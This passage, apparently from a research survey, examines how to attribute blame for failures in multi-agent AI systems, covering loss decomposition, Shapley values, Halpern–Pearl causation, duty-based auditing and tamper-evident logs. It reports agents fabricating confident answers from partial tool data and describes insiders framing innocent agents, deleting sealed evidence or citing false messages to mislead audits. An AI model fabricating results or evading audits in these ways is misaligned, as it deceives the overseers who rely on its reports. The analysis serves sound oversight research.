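The decision not to ship is still a but-for cause of the loss after we add variables for the messages, since shipping would have prevented the loss. The agent-only analysis therefore identifies a real cause, but wrongly attributes the whole loss to it because the analysis omits the other causes.

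Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a car crash, an engineer may point to the road design and a sociologist to the pub nearby, and both can be right. But they suggest that a poor choice can be challenged by adding more variables and checking whether the verdict stabilizes. The agent-only model of the $24.99 order fails this test because adding the settlement message changes the verdict.

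The agent-only baseline in *CausalLoss-Fin* is a simplified version of tools such as Shah's Causal Agent Replay. If an investigator suspected the processor, they could use Shah's tool to change the processor's answer from "pending" to "settled" and see the loss disappear. This would show that the answer mattered, but not which message had gone missing. The tool's automatic search for the responsible step would not make this change, because it resamples the agent's decisions.

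### An exact split that depends on the order

*CausalLoss-Fin* splits every loss into three terms:

*L*(*π*, *w*) = [*L*(*π*, *w*) − *L*(*π*, *w*₀)] + [*L*(*π*, *w*₀) − *L*(*π*\*, *w*₀)] + *L*(*π*\*, *w*₀)

*L* is the loss, *π* is the agent's policy, *π*\* is the best available policy without privileged information, *w* is the case with its faults, and *w*₀ is the same case with every message repaired. The first term is the infrastructure effect, the second is the policy differential, and the third is the residual loss that remains even under *π*\*. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three always add up to the loss. For the $24.99 order, the terms are $28.00, $0 and $0.

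The first two terms can be negative, so they are not shares of the loss. Faults slightly help the policy that ships at the first sign of payment, because a missing message sometimes stops it from shipping too early. Its infrastructure effect is −6.8% of its average loss of $166.60. The policy differential is negative whenever an agent beats *π*\* on an order, which happened in 6.9% of episodes, and it reached −$1,442.60 in one of them. Across all orders, the reading-and-deciding loop lost an average of $134.15, which divides into 59.3% infrastructure, 17.3% policy and 23.4% residual.

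*CausalLoss-Fin* concludes that the question of whether the agent or the system was at fault has an exact answer. The arithmetic is exact, but the answer depends on which comparison comes first. The formula repairs the messages first and then changes the policy. We could equally change the policy first, while the faults are still present:

*L*(*π*, *w*) = [*L*(*π*, *w*) − *L*(*π*\*, *w*)] + [*L*(*π*\*, *w*) − *L*(*π*\*, *w*₀)] + *L*(*π*\*, *w*₀)

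In these experiments, *π*\* is a policy called the finality gate, which takes no irreversible action until a query called the probe confirms whether the payment succeeded. The probe reads the true event log, so message faults never affect the gate, and in *FinalityBench* the gate correctly handles every order with a lost settlement message. Replacing the loop with the gate first therefore removes the whole $28.00 before any message is repaired, so the policy is assigned $28.00 and the infrastructure nothing. With this sequence, the infrastructure effect would be zero for every order and every agent.

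The loop could have used the probe too, which would have taken five simulated seconds. Its failure to do so was a third cause of the loss, along with the two faulty messages, and removing any one of the three would have prevented the loss. Each would have a Shapley value of $9.33.

Whether it is fair to blame the agent depends partly on what it could have found out. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same injected fault and outcome but differ in what the agent could see. Later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, too late or never. The $24.99 order counts as a case where the truth was available in time only if we expect an agent to make the right query.

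### What 545 planted failures show

To compare methods against known answers, *CausalLoss-Fin* starts from orders that an agent handles well, injects chosen faults and checks that a loss appears. This produced 169 episodes with a single harmful fault, 126 with two faults that are harmful only together and 70 with two faults that are each harmful alone. In another 180, the agent lost money without any harmful fault. Every episode also contains harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, a rule that blamed the earliest faulty message scored 100%.

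The table shows how often each method ranked a true cause first, how much infrastructure loss it attributed to the agent, how much the loss fell after the component it identified was repaired, and how many replays it needed per episode.

| Method | Single fault | Harmful only together | Each harmful alone | Agent at fault | Wrongly charged to agent | Loss recovered | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
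| Blame the last action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $114,383.40 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Blame the earliest faulty message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | $0 | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Alter agent steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $114,383.40 | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | $0 | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Minimal sufficient set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 | 100% | 280.1 |

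The agent-only method's zeros follow from its design rather than from the experiment, as *CausalLoss-Fin* acknowledges, because a method without message variables cannot identify a message as the cause. Leaving out those variables cost $114,383.40 in this simulation. The perfect scores for assigning loss to the right side also follow from the design, since all the methods with those scores can intervene on the faults. Whether a method finds the right message is therefore the better test.

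The recovery percentages are shares of $82,488.60 in infrastructure loss, which is less than the $114,383.40. The agent-only method's 0% also depends on assuming that an operator can repair messages but not the agent, but an operator could have rewritten the loop to use the probe. In *FinalityBench*, the loop lost an average of $128.19 per order and the finality gate lost $31.37, so changing the agent was very effective, though the agent-only method recommended a different repair.

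A minimal sufficient set contains the fewest messages whose combined repair eliminates the loss. *CausalLoss-Fin* searched for one by starting with single messages, and never had to go beyond pairs. The search needs less than a hundredth as many replays as Shapley values do because it stops when it finds a repair that works. However, it can miss real causes. On the $24.99 order, it would return either the dropped message or the reordering, so an engineer who saw only that result wouldn't learn about the other fault.

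Repairing one message at a time works unless faults interact. In 27.8% of the episodes with infrastructure loss, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the effect of repairing everything. In 5.6%, no single repair helped, but repairing everything did. These rates come from Sharma's fault generator, and nobody has measured them in a real payment system.

Averages over a benchmark can hide a fault that matters in one run. *FinalityBench* found that switching off message reordering for all orders changed no policy's average loss, yet undoing one reordering saved $28.00 on this order. This may be partly because *CausalLoss-Fin* repairs a message completely, including any delay, whereas switching off reordering leaves the delay.

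### Two faults that need each other and two that don't

In a variant of the forest-fire example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, the fire needs both the lightning and the match. We call such faults joint because they are harmful only together, and we call overdetermining faults redundant because either is enough alone. The $24.99 order had joint faults, while the stale note and faulty lookup tool in the refund case were redundant.

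Two joint faults get the same Shapley values as two redundant faults, one half each. When we add the faults one at a time, the failure appears with the second fault if they are joint and with the first if they are redundant. Each fault comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so either way it triggers the failure in half of them.

| | Joint faults | Redundant faults |
|---|---|---|
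| Failure occurs if | *A* and *B* | *A* or *B* |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Degrees of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Repair only one | failure disappears | failure remains |
| Minimal sufficient repair | *A* alone, or *B* alone | *A* and *B* together |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) gives a general reason for the tie. With two contributors, each one's Shapley value is its unique contribution, plus half of what both provide redundantly, plus half of what they provide only in combination. Because the last two quantities are added together, the Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish them.

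The Shapley interaction index separates them. For two faults it is

*v*(both) − *v*(*A* only) − *v*(*B* only) + *v*(neither),

where *v* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. As *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) explains, we can expect a positive value when members are effective only together and a negative one when each can manage alone. The index uses the same four outcomes as the Shapley values, so reporting it requires no more replays.

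The distinction affects repairs. With joint faults, an engineer can fix whichever is cheaper. On the $24.99 order, fixing either message saves $28.00, twice its Shapley value, but the other fault remains and may cause a loss when it combines with another fault. With redundant faults, fixing only one saves nothing. An engineer who tests fixes one at a time would see no improvement from either and might discard both, even though the two together would work.

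*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes joint from redundant faults by returning every minimal repair instead of one. Joint faults produce two separate repairs, while redundant faults produce a single repair with two parts. (Li and colleagues use "joint" in the opposite sense, for failures that need both repairs.) When each fault is either present or repaired, these minimal repairs are the same sets that the Halpern–Pearl definition counts as causes when the witness is empty.

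Li and colleagues tested their method on 90 artificial workflows, with equal numbers of single, joint and redundant faults. Replaying one repair at a time missed every redundant pair. Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley values identified every redundant pair, but gave the wrong list of repairs in the other 60 workflows. This is partly a result of the set-up, because always choosing two messages excludes repairs that need only one. Li and colleagues' method found the complete list of repairs every time, with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying every message and every pair of messages.

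The method needs fewer replays because it uses a graph of which messages fed into which. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the graph's links, accuracy fell from 100% to 55%. The method also cannot handle two faults when one lies upstream of the other. It was right in all 24 cases of a small test with real language-model agents, but the agents used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic tasks, and the correct replacement messages were already known.

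### Would a language model make the same mistake?

*CausalLoss-Fin* tests only deterministic policies in one simulated environment, and its exact replays depend on this setup. Infrastructure faults in this environment can harm an agent only by distorting what it sees, so modeling a fault that moved money directly would require more variables.

Language models might avoid the $28.00 loss. Sharma tested three Gemini models on 86 *FinalityBench* episodes, and they used the probe in 99.6% of them without being told to prefer it. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 93.0% of the episodes correctly, the same as the finality gate. The loop's 59.3% infrastructure figure is therefore probably a poor guide to current language-model agents that have a reliable probe.

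Many tools have no such probe, and language models then often accept bad data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected tool faults into 2,100 runs with four language models. One agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool returned partial data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied access, they did so in 15.3% of runs and usually admitted that they couldn't get the data.

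The type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in these wrong answers, and the choice of model only 3.8%. Adding a second language model to monitor the agent, and code to check the agent's final answers against tool outputs, cut wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. Some of these failures therefore had at least two possible fixes, one to the tool and one to the scaffold.

### Finding an injected fault in the trajectory

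In all these tests the investigators knew which fault they had injected, but in practice an investigator often has only the trajectory. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) study agents that answer questions through several searches, called hops. They inject a fault at one hop, let the agent continue, and test whether various methods can find that hop afterwards.

In one test, an agent had to name the president of a country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. The agent found Indonesia at the first hop, East Timor at the second and President Francisco Guterres at the third. Pothuru and colleagues then changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second hop's documents, and the agent reported that the president's name was not in its sources. A language model that read the trajectory picked the third hop as the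 cause of the failure, and two other methods picked the first. Only a method called frozen-hop repair correctly picked the second.

Frozen-hop repair restores the documents at one hop, keeps all the later documents as they were, and has the agent answer again. This resembles the test for a direct effect in Mahale's four-step chain. Another method also restores one hop but lets the agent redo all the later searches. Both methods start at the first hop and stop when a repair produces the right answer.

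Among 51 failed runs with a changed fact at the second hop, frozen-hop repair found the right hop in 59%, the language-model judge in 49% and the rival method in 14%. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The rival method had found 92% of the faults at the first hop, and its procedure probably explains both figures. When it "repairs" a sound first hop, the agent searches again at the second and gets clean documents, because the injected change affected only the original run. The agent then answers correctly, so the method wrongly identifies the first hop as the faulty one. Resampling an inert step in Mahale's chain misleads an investigator in the same way.

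Faults other than changed facts can be hard to locate too. Pothuru and colleagues also gave agents empty, irrelevant or misleading search results. When the fault was at the second or third hop, the judge and frozen-hop repair found the right hop in only 25–48% of the failed runs. Both had access to the correct answer, which an investigator may not have. The samples were small, and the study had no control to show how often the agents would have failed without a fault.

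Results from other systems vary widely. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications. The best detector, a language model given one trajectory at a time, named the right type in 24.8% of cases, and no detector got both type and location right in more than 22%. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that flagged the right stage of a document-search pipeline in 90% of the runs where an injected fault took effect. Those pipelines have at most five standard stages, and the logs record each stage's input and output. Some of the faults in the multi-agent applications look normal in a trajectory. For example, a safety check leaves the same "pass" whether it approves a request rightly or wrongly.

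Naveed and colleagues also examined 1,500 runs without injected faults. Of the 357 that gave wrong answers, 71% had a fault in some stage before the language model wrote the answer. But more than a third of all runs with a faulty stage still gave a correct answer, so the earlier faults didn't necessarily cause all of those wrong answers.

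## A team of solvers with an aggregator that should have checked them

An early mistake often does no harm because a later component catches it. If the later component was supposed to catch it and didn't, an investigator could blame either component. Suppose three language models solve the same maths problem, and an aggregator must return the answer most of them gave. Two solvers answer 42. The third also works out 42 but reports 40, and the aggregator returns 40. The team would have succeeded if the third solver had reported 42, or if the aggregator had followed its rule.

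Researchers disagree about which component to blame. Labelling the agent that made the decisive mistake would put the blame on the solver. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the aggregator, because their labelling rule blames the component that was supposed to catch a mistake and missed its chance. Du and Chen would blame both. Their system, Audita, combines the Halpern–Pearl definition, degrees of responsibility and replay, and adds duties, which are obligations assigned to components in advance, such as returning the majority answer.

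### From signed messages to a verdict

Audita has each agent sign every message, list the earlier messages it is acting on and state the effect it intends. At regular intervals, a recorder seals the new messages so that nobody can later alter them unnoticed. After a failure, Audita follows the lists backwards to find the messages that led to it.

A gate then drops any message whose intended effect never occurred. For example, it drops a command to a robot if a supervisor stopped the robot before it could carry out the command. Audita applies the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and gives each agent its highest degree of responsibility. In the maths example, the third solver and the aggregator each get a degree of 1.

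Next, Audita removes each proposed cause and runs the agents again. It reports the cause only if the risk of failure falls by at least a margin set in advance. One rerun is enough when the model and its random draws are fixed and the server handles one replay at a time. With a hosted model, Audita has to compare failure rates over many reruns. By Du and Chen's formula, with 100 reruns of each version, the observed drop would have to exceed the margin by about 30 percentage points to reach 95% confidence. With 1,000 reruns of each, it would have to exceed the margin by about nine points.

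The verdict has the four parts of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. Audita finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the failure. A planner that gave the solvers a sensible plan may have been necessary for the wrong answer, but it breached no duty. If an agent breaches a duty without affecting the outcome, Audita reports the breach but finds that the agent did not cause the harm.

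### Three sets of 480 maths runs

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, using school maths problems from GSM8K. They generated three sets of 480 runs, with some injected faults, and got 57, 47 and 41 failures. A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 56, 43 and 39 of these. (The paper gives the range as 95–98%, but 43 out of 47 is 91%.)

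Each method's score was the distance between its degrees of responsibility and a reference set. The published scores are consistent with scaling both sets to add up to 1 and measuring error as the fraction of blame that falls on the wrong agents. If this is the calculation, a judge that names only the solver in the maths example has an error of 0.5.

| Method | Error | Standard deviation over the three sets |
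|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 | 0.017 |
| Single-step replay | 0.408 | 0.020 |
| Halpern–Pearl grading without duties | 0.408 | 0.020 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.042 |
| Full verdict, with the answer key | 0.170 | 0.035 |
| Full verdict, without the answer key | 0.159 | 0.030 |

Halpern–Pearl grading did no better than replaying one step at a time, probably because nearly every failure needed both a solver's mistake and the aggregator's. Changing either one prevents such a failure, so single-step replay identifies both mistakes as causes. The Halpern–Pearl definition has an advantage only when causes duplicate or replace one another.

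Much of the remaining error probably comes from blaming agents that were necessary for the failure but did nothing wrong. If the planner's message was also necessary in the maths example, both methods divide the blame equally among three agents, so the planner gets a third. Adding duties to the methods removes the planner's share, because the planner did nothing wrong.

Du and Chen say the duty layer separates their verdict from other methods. The layer accounts for the improvement from 0.408 to 0.170, but Shapley values reached 0.223 without any duties. The gap between 0.223 and 0.170 is not much larger than the variation between sets. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B model, Shapley values were more accurate than the full verdict, at 0.041 against 0.111.

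The version without the answer key does slightly better because the version with the key counts honest errors as breaches, and the reference doesn't. Suppose the third solver misread the problem and reasoned consistently to 40. It breached no duty, since its only duty was to report the answer it had derived. Whoever maintains the team would still want to know that the solver misread the problem.

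The reference also favours Audita more generally, because it is itself a Halpern–Pearl grade restricted to agents that breached a duty. A method that ignores duties must therefore be wrong whenever an innocent agent was necessary for the failure. The experiment shows how much duties matter under this definition of responsibility, but not whether a court or a repair engineer would accept the definition.

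When Du and Chen changed only the duty standard and left the causal facts alone, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that anyone reporting a verdict should also state the duty standard used to reach it.

### Things that did not happen

A duty also determines which omissions can be causes. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors where Billy stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. The other 99 didn't treat him either. If the causal model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes under the plain definition.

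*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and Hitchcock, sets out four philosophical positions on such cases, using the example of a neighbour who doesn't water some flowers, which then die. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions cause anything. Lewis and Schaffer accept them as genuine causes, while Dowe and Hall give them a secondary causal status. McGrath counts the omission as a cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

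Audita in effect follows McGrath by creating a variable for a missing action only if an agent had a registered duty to take it. To test the omission, it inserts the action that the duty required. For example, if a supervisor failed to halt a robot, Audita runs the approved supervisor policy on the recorded sensor readings and inserts the halt that the policy would have ordered. The specification therefore determines the "correct" replacement, which is hard to choose for a language model's decisions.

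In the refund case, the missing approval step would count as a cause only if somebody had given the scaffold a duty to require approval. A company could therefore avoid blame for omissions by registering few duties. The law partly prevents this because companies don't write all the standards. In Halpern's example, a court could treat a seat belt as a cause of a death if it was below the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force.

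Harm can result even when no agent breaches a duty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, and concludes that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. Audita would list these agents as involved and none as culpable. That may be accurate, but it leaves open who should pay.

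### The legal test of a necessary element

Lawyers address the failings of the but-for test with the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. It counts an event as a cause if the event was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. By this test, the stale note and the faulty tool are both causes of the first refund agent's failure, because either one completes a sufficient set with the two missing safeguards.

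Du and Chen prove that the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition pick out the same components when adding a fault can never prevent a failure. In the refund example, the minimal sufficient sets are {*L*, *S*, *M*} and {*L*, *S*, *T*}. The Halpern–Pearl causes, {*L*}, {*S*} and {*M*, *T*}, are the minimal repairs that break both sets, and together they contain the same four components. The NESS test only classifies each component as a cause or not, while the degree of responsibility also reflects the size of the repair.

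Preemption is harder for the NESS test. In a case Halpern discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison acts. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright replies that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and drinking are just as sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way, and that the test has no definition of "sufficient".

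In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) argues that structural equations can supply the missing definition. Wright distinguishes deriving an outcome by logic from producing it through a causal law, and Beckers treats each equation as a summary of such laws. Wright is sceptical of formal accounts based on structural equations, but Beckers thinks Wright's objections apply only to the counterfactual definitions that usually accompany the equations.

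Audita avoids Halpern's problem by using the gate, which removes Claire's poison before grading because it never took effect. As a result, the witness is always empty in the models that Du and Chen test, and Audita's handling of preemption depends entirely on the gate.

That may not be enough for the backup refund agent. The gate would drop the tool, which never ran, and the note would then get a degree of 1. But if the confirming replay only deleted the note, the scaffold would call the tool and the refund would still go out. Audita doesn't report a cause that fails its replay, so it could miss the note unless the replay also blocked the tool call. Du and Chen's proof doesn't cover this agent, because one of its faults keeps another from acting.

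### Five kinds of factory accident

CulpaBench, Du and Chen's benchmark, contains simulated factory accidents with known causes. The table shows the average error for each structure across 300 random versions. The judge is a language model that reads the whole record at once.

| Method | Redundancy | Inert twin | Preemption | Omission | Chain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
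| Single-step replay | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.452 |
| Halpern–Pearl grading without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.367 |
| Full verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundancy structure, two planners each issue a dangerous command, and either command is enough to cause the failure. A dispatcher passes the commands on and a robot acts on them. The equation is the same as in the refund case, with the dispatcher and robot in place of the two missing safeguards. Shapley values therefore assign 5/12 of the blame to the dispatcher and 5/12 to the robot, although only the planners are culpable. The misplaced blame totals 10/12, which is the published error of 0.833. Halpern–Pearl grading gives the dispatcher and robot 1 each and the planners 1/2 each, so it misplaces two thirds of the blame. Single-step replay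 finds only the dispatcher and robot. A judge that names one planner identifies half of the culpable components.

The inert twin has the same transcript, but a lockout stopped the second planner's command from taking effect. The first planner, the dispatcher and the robot were each necessary for the accident, so all three methods that don't use duties give the guilty planner only a third of the blame. The judge does almost perfectly here only because naming one planner happens to be right in this case. It can't distinguish the two accidents from the transcript, but Audita can because its gate checks what physically happened.

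In the preemption structure, a supervisor halts a dangerous command and a later command causes the accident. Single-step replay correctly identifies the later command as the cause, because removing it doesn't bring the halted one back. The same method would fail on the backup refund agent. CulpaBench therefore doesn't test the kind of preemption for which the Halpern–Pearl definition needs its witness. Shapley values are slightly wrong here, probably because some combinations leave out the halt and let the first command run.

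In the omission structure, a supervisor should have halted a robot when a person approached but didn't. Single-step replay can delete the robot's command, but it can't delete a halt that was never sent. Halpern–Pearl grading identifies the omission as a cause, but it also counts the component that issued the robot's permitted command. Du and Chen attribute the judges' errors to the requirement to name one culprit, even when the cause is shared or missing from the record.

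In the chain, a planner introduces an error and other agents pass it on. The reference appears to split the blame equally between two agents, so a judge that named only the planner would count as half wrong, even though an engineer might well prefer that answer.

Without duties, Halpern–Pearl grading has a larger average error than the judge. The full verdict's perfect scores mostly show that the software implements its own definition correctly. Du and Chen computed the reference with separate code, and the comparison exposed a bug that had made the gate excuse halts whose bad timing caused accidents.

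Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents. Of these, 11 involved a missing safeguard, only one involved a chain of delegation, and none involved redundancy. They still included redundancy because legal and philosophical writers treat it as important, so the benchmark's average is a poor guide to how often each method would fail in a real factory.

Analysis time could also be a problem in larger accidents. It roughly doubles with each additional candidate, rising from 0.92 seconds for eight to 62.1 seconds for 14. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour.

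### Accidents with no culprit

Some CulpaBench accidents come from the environment and involve no agent. In 300 of these, Audita blamed nobody. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, in all three prompt formats, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer.

Judges also overlooked agents that caused accidents by failing to act. In 74 further accidents, a machine started while a worker was maintaining it because nobody had issued the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the candidates listed in the prompt included the agent that should have issued the halt.

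The judges in these tests were open models from the Qwen2.5 generation. Other evidence suggests that language models don't always accuse someone. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six agents each file a report and a language model audits the reports. The auditor accused nobody in 7,996 cases where nothing was wrong and no agent had raised an alarm. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one model running the supply chain and 62.6% with another.

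Every CulpaBench case begins with an accident, whereas no harm had occurred in Arslan's clean cases. An accident may prompt a judge to look for a culprit, much as a false alarm does, but neither study tests this directly.

### How an insider makes an innocent agent a cause

An agent can deliberately make someone else's harmless action a cause of an accident. In one of Du and Chen's attacks, an insider issues a dangerous command only if a particular message from the victim has arrived, and cites that message. The accident would not have happened without the message, so the victim is a but-for cause, and a faithful replay will confirm it.

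Another attack removes an alternative cause. The victim sends a vehicle down a corridor, where it collides with something because a third agent is breaking the speed limit. If the insider had followed its usual plan, it would have sent a second vehicle down the corridor, and there would have been a collision whatever the victim did. Instead, it sends that vehicle elsewhere. This change doesn't cause the collision, but it makes the victim's choice necessary for it. This is a strange way to frame the victim, since it makes the accident easier to avoid.

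Across 600 simulated incidents, these attacks always raised the victim's degree of responsibility to 1. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had breached no duty. Du and Chen prove more generally that an agent whose own recorded conduct complied with its duties cannot be found culpable, whatever the others do. They acknowledge that the result is "sound by careful construction", since the definition of culpability already requires a breach. The result does not protect an agent whose assigned duties were unreasonable.

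A second theorem covers the case where the insider's departures from a declared standard of behaviour made a compliant victim more responsible. Audita can then identify a set of departures that did so and confirm the finding by replay. A different declared standard can produce a different finding.

The law treats some of these cases differently. In an example Halpern takes from Hart and Honoré, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was careless, the law considers Anne a cause of the fire, but if he acted maliciously, it does not. Audita protects only agents that followed the rules. Under Audita, Anne would be culpable either way, because she breached a duty and the fire would not have started without her spill.

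Another theorem shows that if agents can make honest mistakes, no auditing rule based only on their recorded conduct can both clear every compliant agent and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. Doing both would require working out the correct answer to the original task.

### What a sealed record leaves out

All of this depends on the record. Audita computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each message and combines the hashes in a tree until one remains at the top. Changing any message changes the top hash, and each batch also includes the previous batch's hash. The vendor, operator, insurer and regulator can keep copies of these hashes. Checking that a message belongs to the record takes little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

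In Du and Chen's tests, forged messages never changed Audita's verdict. When Du and Chen added the same forgeries to an unsigned copy of the record, the error rose to 0.365 and an innocent agent was blamed in all 450 tests.

Deleting messages does more damage, but the seal shows that something is missing. Audita then gives a range of possible degrees. If someone deletes one planner's command in the redundancy structure, the other planner's degree becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, because it might have been the only cause. Du and Chen prove that an agent cannot lower its minimum degree by deleting evidence without leaving a visible gap. The proof covers only messages the recorder has already sealed.

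A seal cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the scaffold's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28. If the company that wrote the scaffold also keeps the only log, signing that log will not settle a dispute about what the scaffold did.

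These records have no settled format either. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard in which each record includes a hash of the previous one and signatures are optional. Du and Chen point out that this draft has no way to record which earlier messages an agent was acting on, information Audita needs in order to trace causes. Audita gets that information from the agents, so an agent that cites the wrong message can misdirect the investigation.

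A signature also shows only who wrote a message, not whether it is true. In Arslan's supply chain, the reports included each agent's opinion about where the fault began. When none of the agents had suggested the true origin, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases, and deleting the line with the opinion raised this to 45.2%. When an agent had suggested it, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. These figures are for one of the two models that ran the supply chain. Audita doesn't count one agent's assertions as evidence of another's conduct, which protects it from false accusations but also makes it ignore correct ones.

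Agents can also influence one another outside the recorded channel, for example through a shared environment. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination out of that channel, Audita could no longer detect 0.157 of the responsibility. It didn't assign that share to another agent in any of 1,200 tests, but it can clear an agent only on the basis of what was recorded.

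## Bad memories and imperfectly restored states

An agent sometimes acts on notes that its own model wrote days or weeks earlier. A false note can stay in the memory store through many successful runs before it causes harm, and by then several components have handled it.

### One false note and four faults

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent whether sale items can be returned. They can't, but the model misreads the policy and saves a note that sale items are refundable. The memory store should delete notes after a week, but a bug prevents it from deleting this one. A month later, the customer asks for a refund. The retrieval code, which searches the memory store and adds what it finds to the prompt, returns the old note but not the current policy. The model relies on the note and issues the refund.

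Each variable is 1 if the fault is present.

- *W*: the model writes a false note.
- *K*: the memory store keeps it too long.
- *R*: the retrieval code, here part of the scaffold, returns it in place of the policy.
- *U*: the model pays without checking the policy.

*F* = *W* and *K* and *R* and *U*

Correcting any one of the four faults in a replay prevents the refund. Each fault is therefore a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 under the Halpern–Pearl definition, and each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Resampling can show an effect only at the model's two decisions, because the store and the retrieval code do the same thing every time. Audita would find the store culpable for keeping the note, but only because the store had a duty to delete old notes.

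*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest decisive fault. Its tool records every operation that writes to memory, reads from it or produces an answer, and links each one to the operations that used its output. An operation is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, assuming everything downstream then worked ideally. In the refund case, the earliest decisive fault is the writing of the note.

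Read literally, the definition can blame a harmless error, because it assumes that all later operations run ideally. Suppose the model misspelt the customer's name while summarizing the request, and then misread the policy. The definition picks the misspelling, because assuming ideal execution afterwards removes the misreading too. A real replay would expose this, but Deng and colleagues don't run one, arguing that it would take too many resources and that later operations might still fail. They labelled 160 failures from four memory systems by hand. With GPT-5.4, their tool found the labelled operation in 38% of cases, and a simpler version that searches the log as text found it in 46%. The same model found it in 19% of cases when it read the log in one go.

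### Deleting the note after the damage

Now suppose that when the model saved the note, it also ticked a "refund approved" box on the order. A month later, either the note or the tick is enough for it to pay. Let *D* be 1 if the box is ticked:

*D* = *W*

*F* = *U* and ((*W* and *K* and *R*) or *D*)

| Fault | Responsibility, note only | Shapley value, note only | Responsibility, note and tick | Shapley value, note and tick |
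|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W*, false note written | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *K*, note kept | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *R*, note returned | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *U*, no check | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

*K* and *R* now have a degree of 1/2 because each forms a joint cause with the tick. Their Shapley values fall to 0 because the false note never exists without the tick, so repairing the store or the retrieval code never changes the outcome.

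An investigator who restores the agent to the moment before the refund and deletes the note will see it pay anyway, and may conclude that the note was harmless. Going back a month and correcting the misreading prevents the refund, because the agent then creates neither the note nor the tick. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the first comparison as a direct effect, the effect of changing what the agent sees while leaving the world as it is. An investigator who wants the total effect of the mistake has to restore the run to a point before it happened, or correct both the history and the world. Correcting only the history may also produce a combination that would never arise. Here the agent would remember that the item is non-refundable while the order is marked "approved".

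A method that needs less computation has a related problem. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal an agent's history to the model one piece at a time and record how much each piece raises the log-probability of the action the agent took. In one example, an agent refunds a customer who had only asked about a late parcel, and the method traces the refund to a remembered note that past refunds had earned high scores. But each piece gets credit only for what it adds to the pieces before it. If the ticked box comes first in the prompt and already makes a refund nearly certain, the note will score close to zero, even though it would have been enough alone. The method also can't show how the note came to be false.

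### Code that an agent inherits from itself

When a coding agent works from a damaged state, the damage is often in code it wrote earlier. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) groups 304 bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of related bugs. In one condition, the agent started each bug from a repository with the human developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs. In another, it started from the repository as its own earlier fixes had left it.

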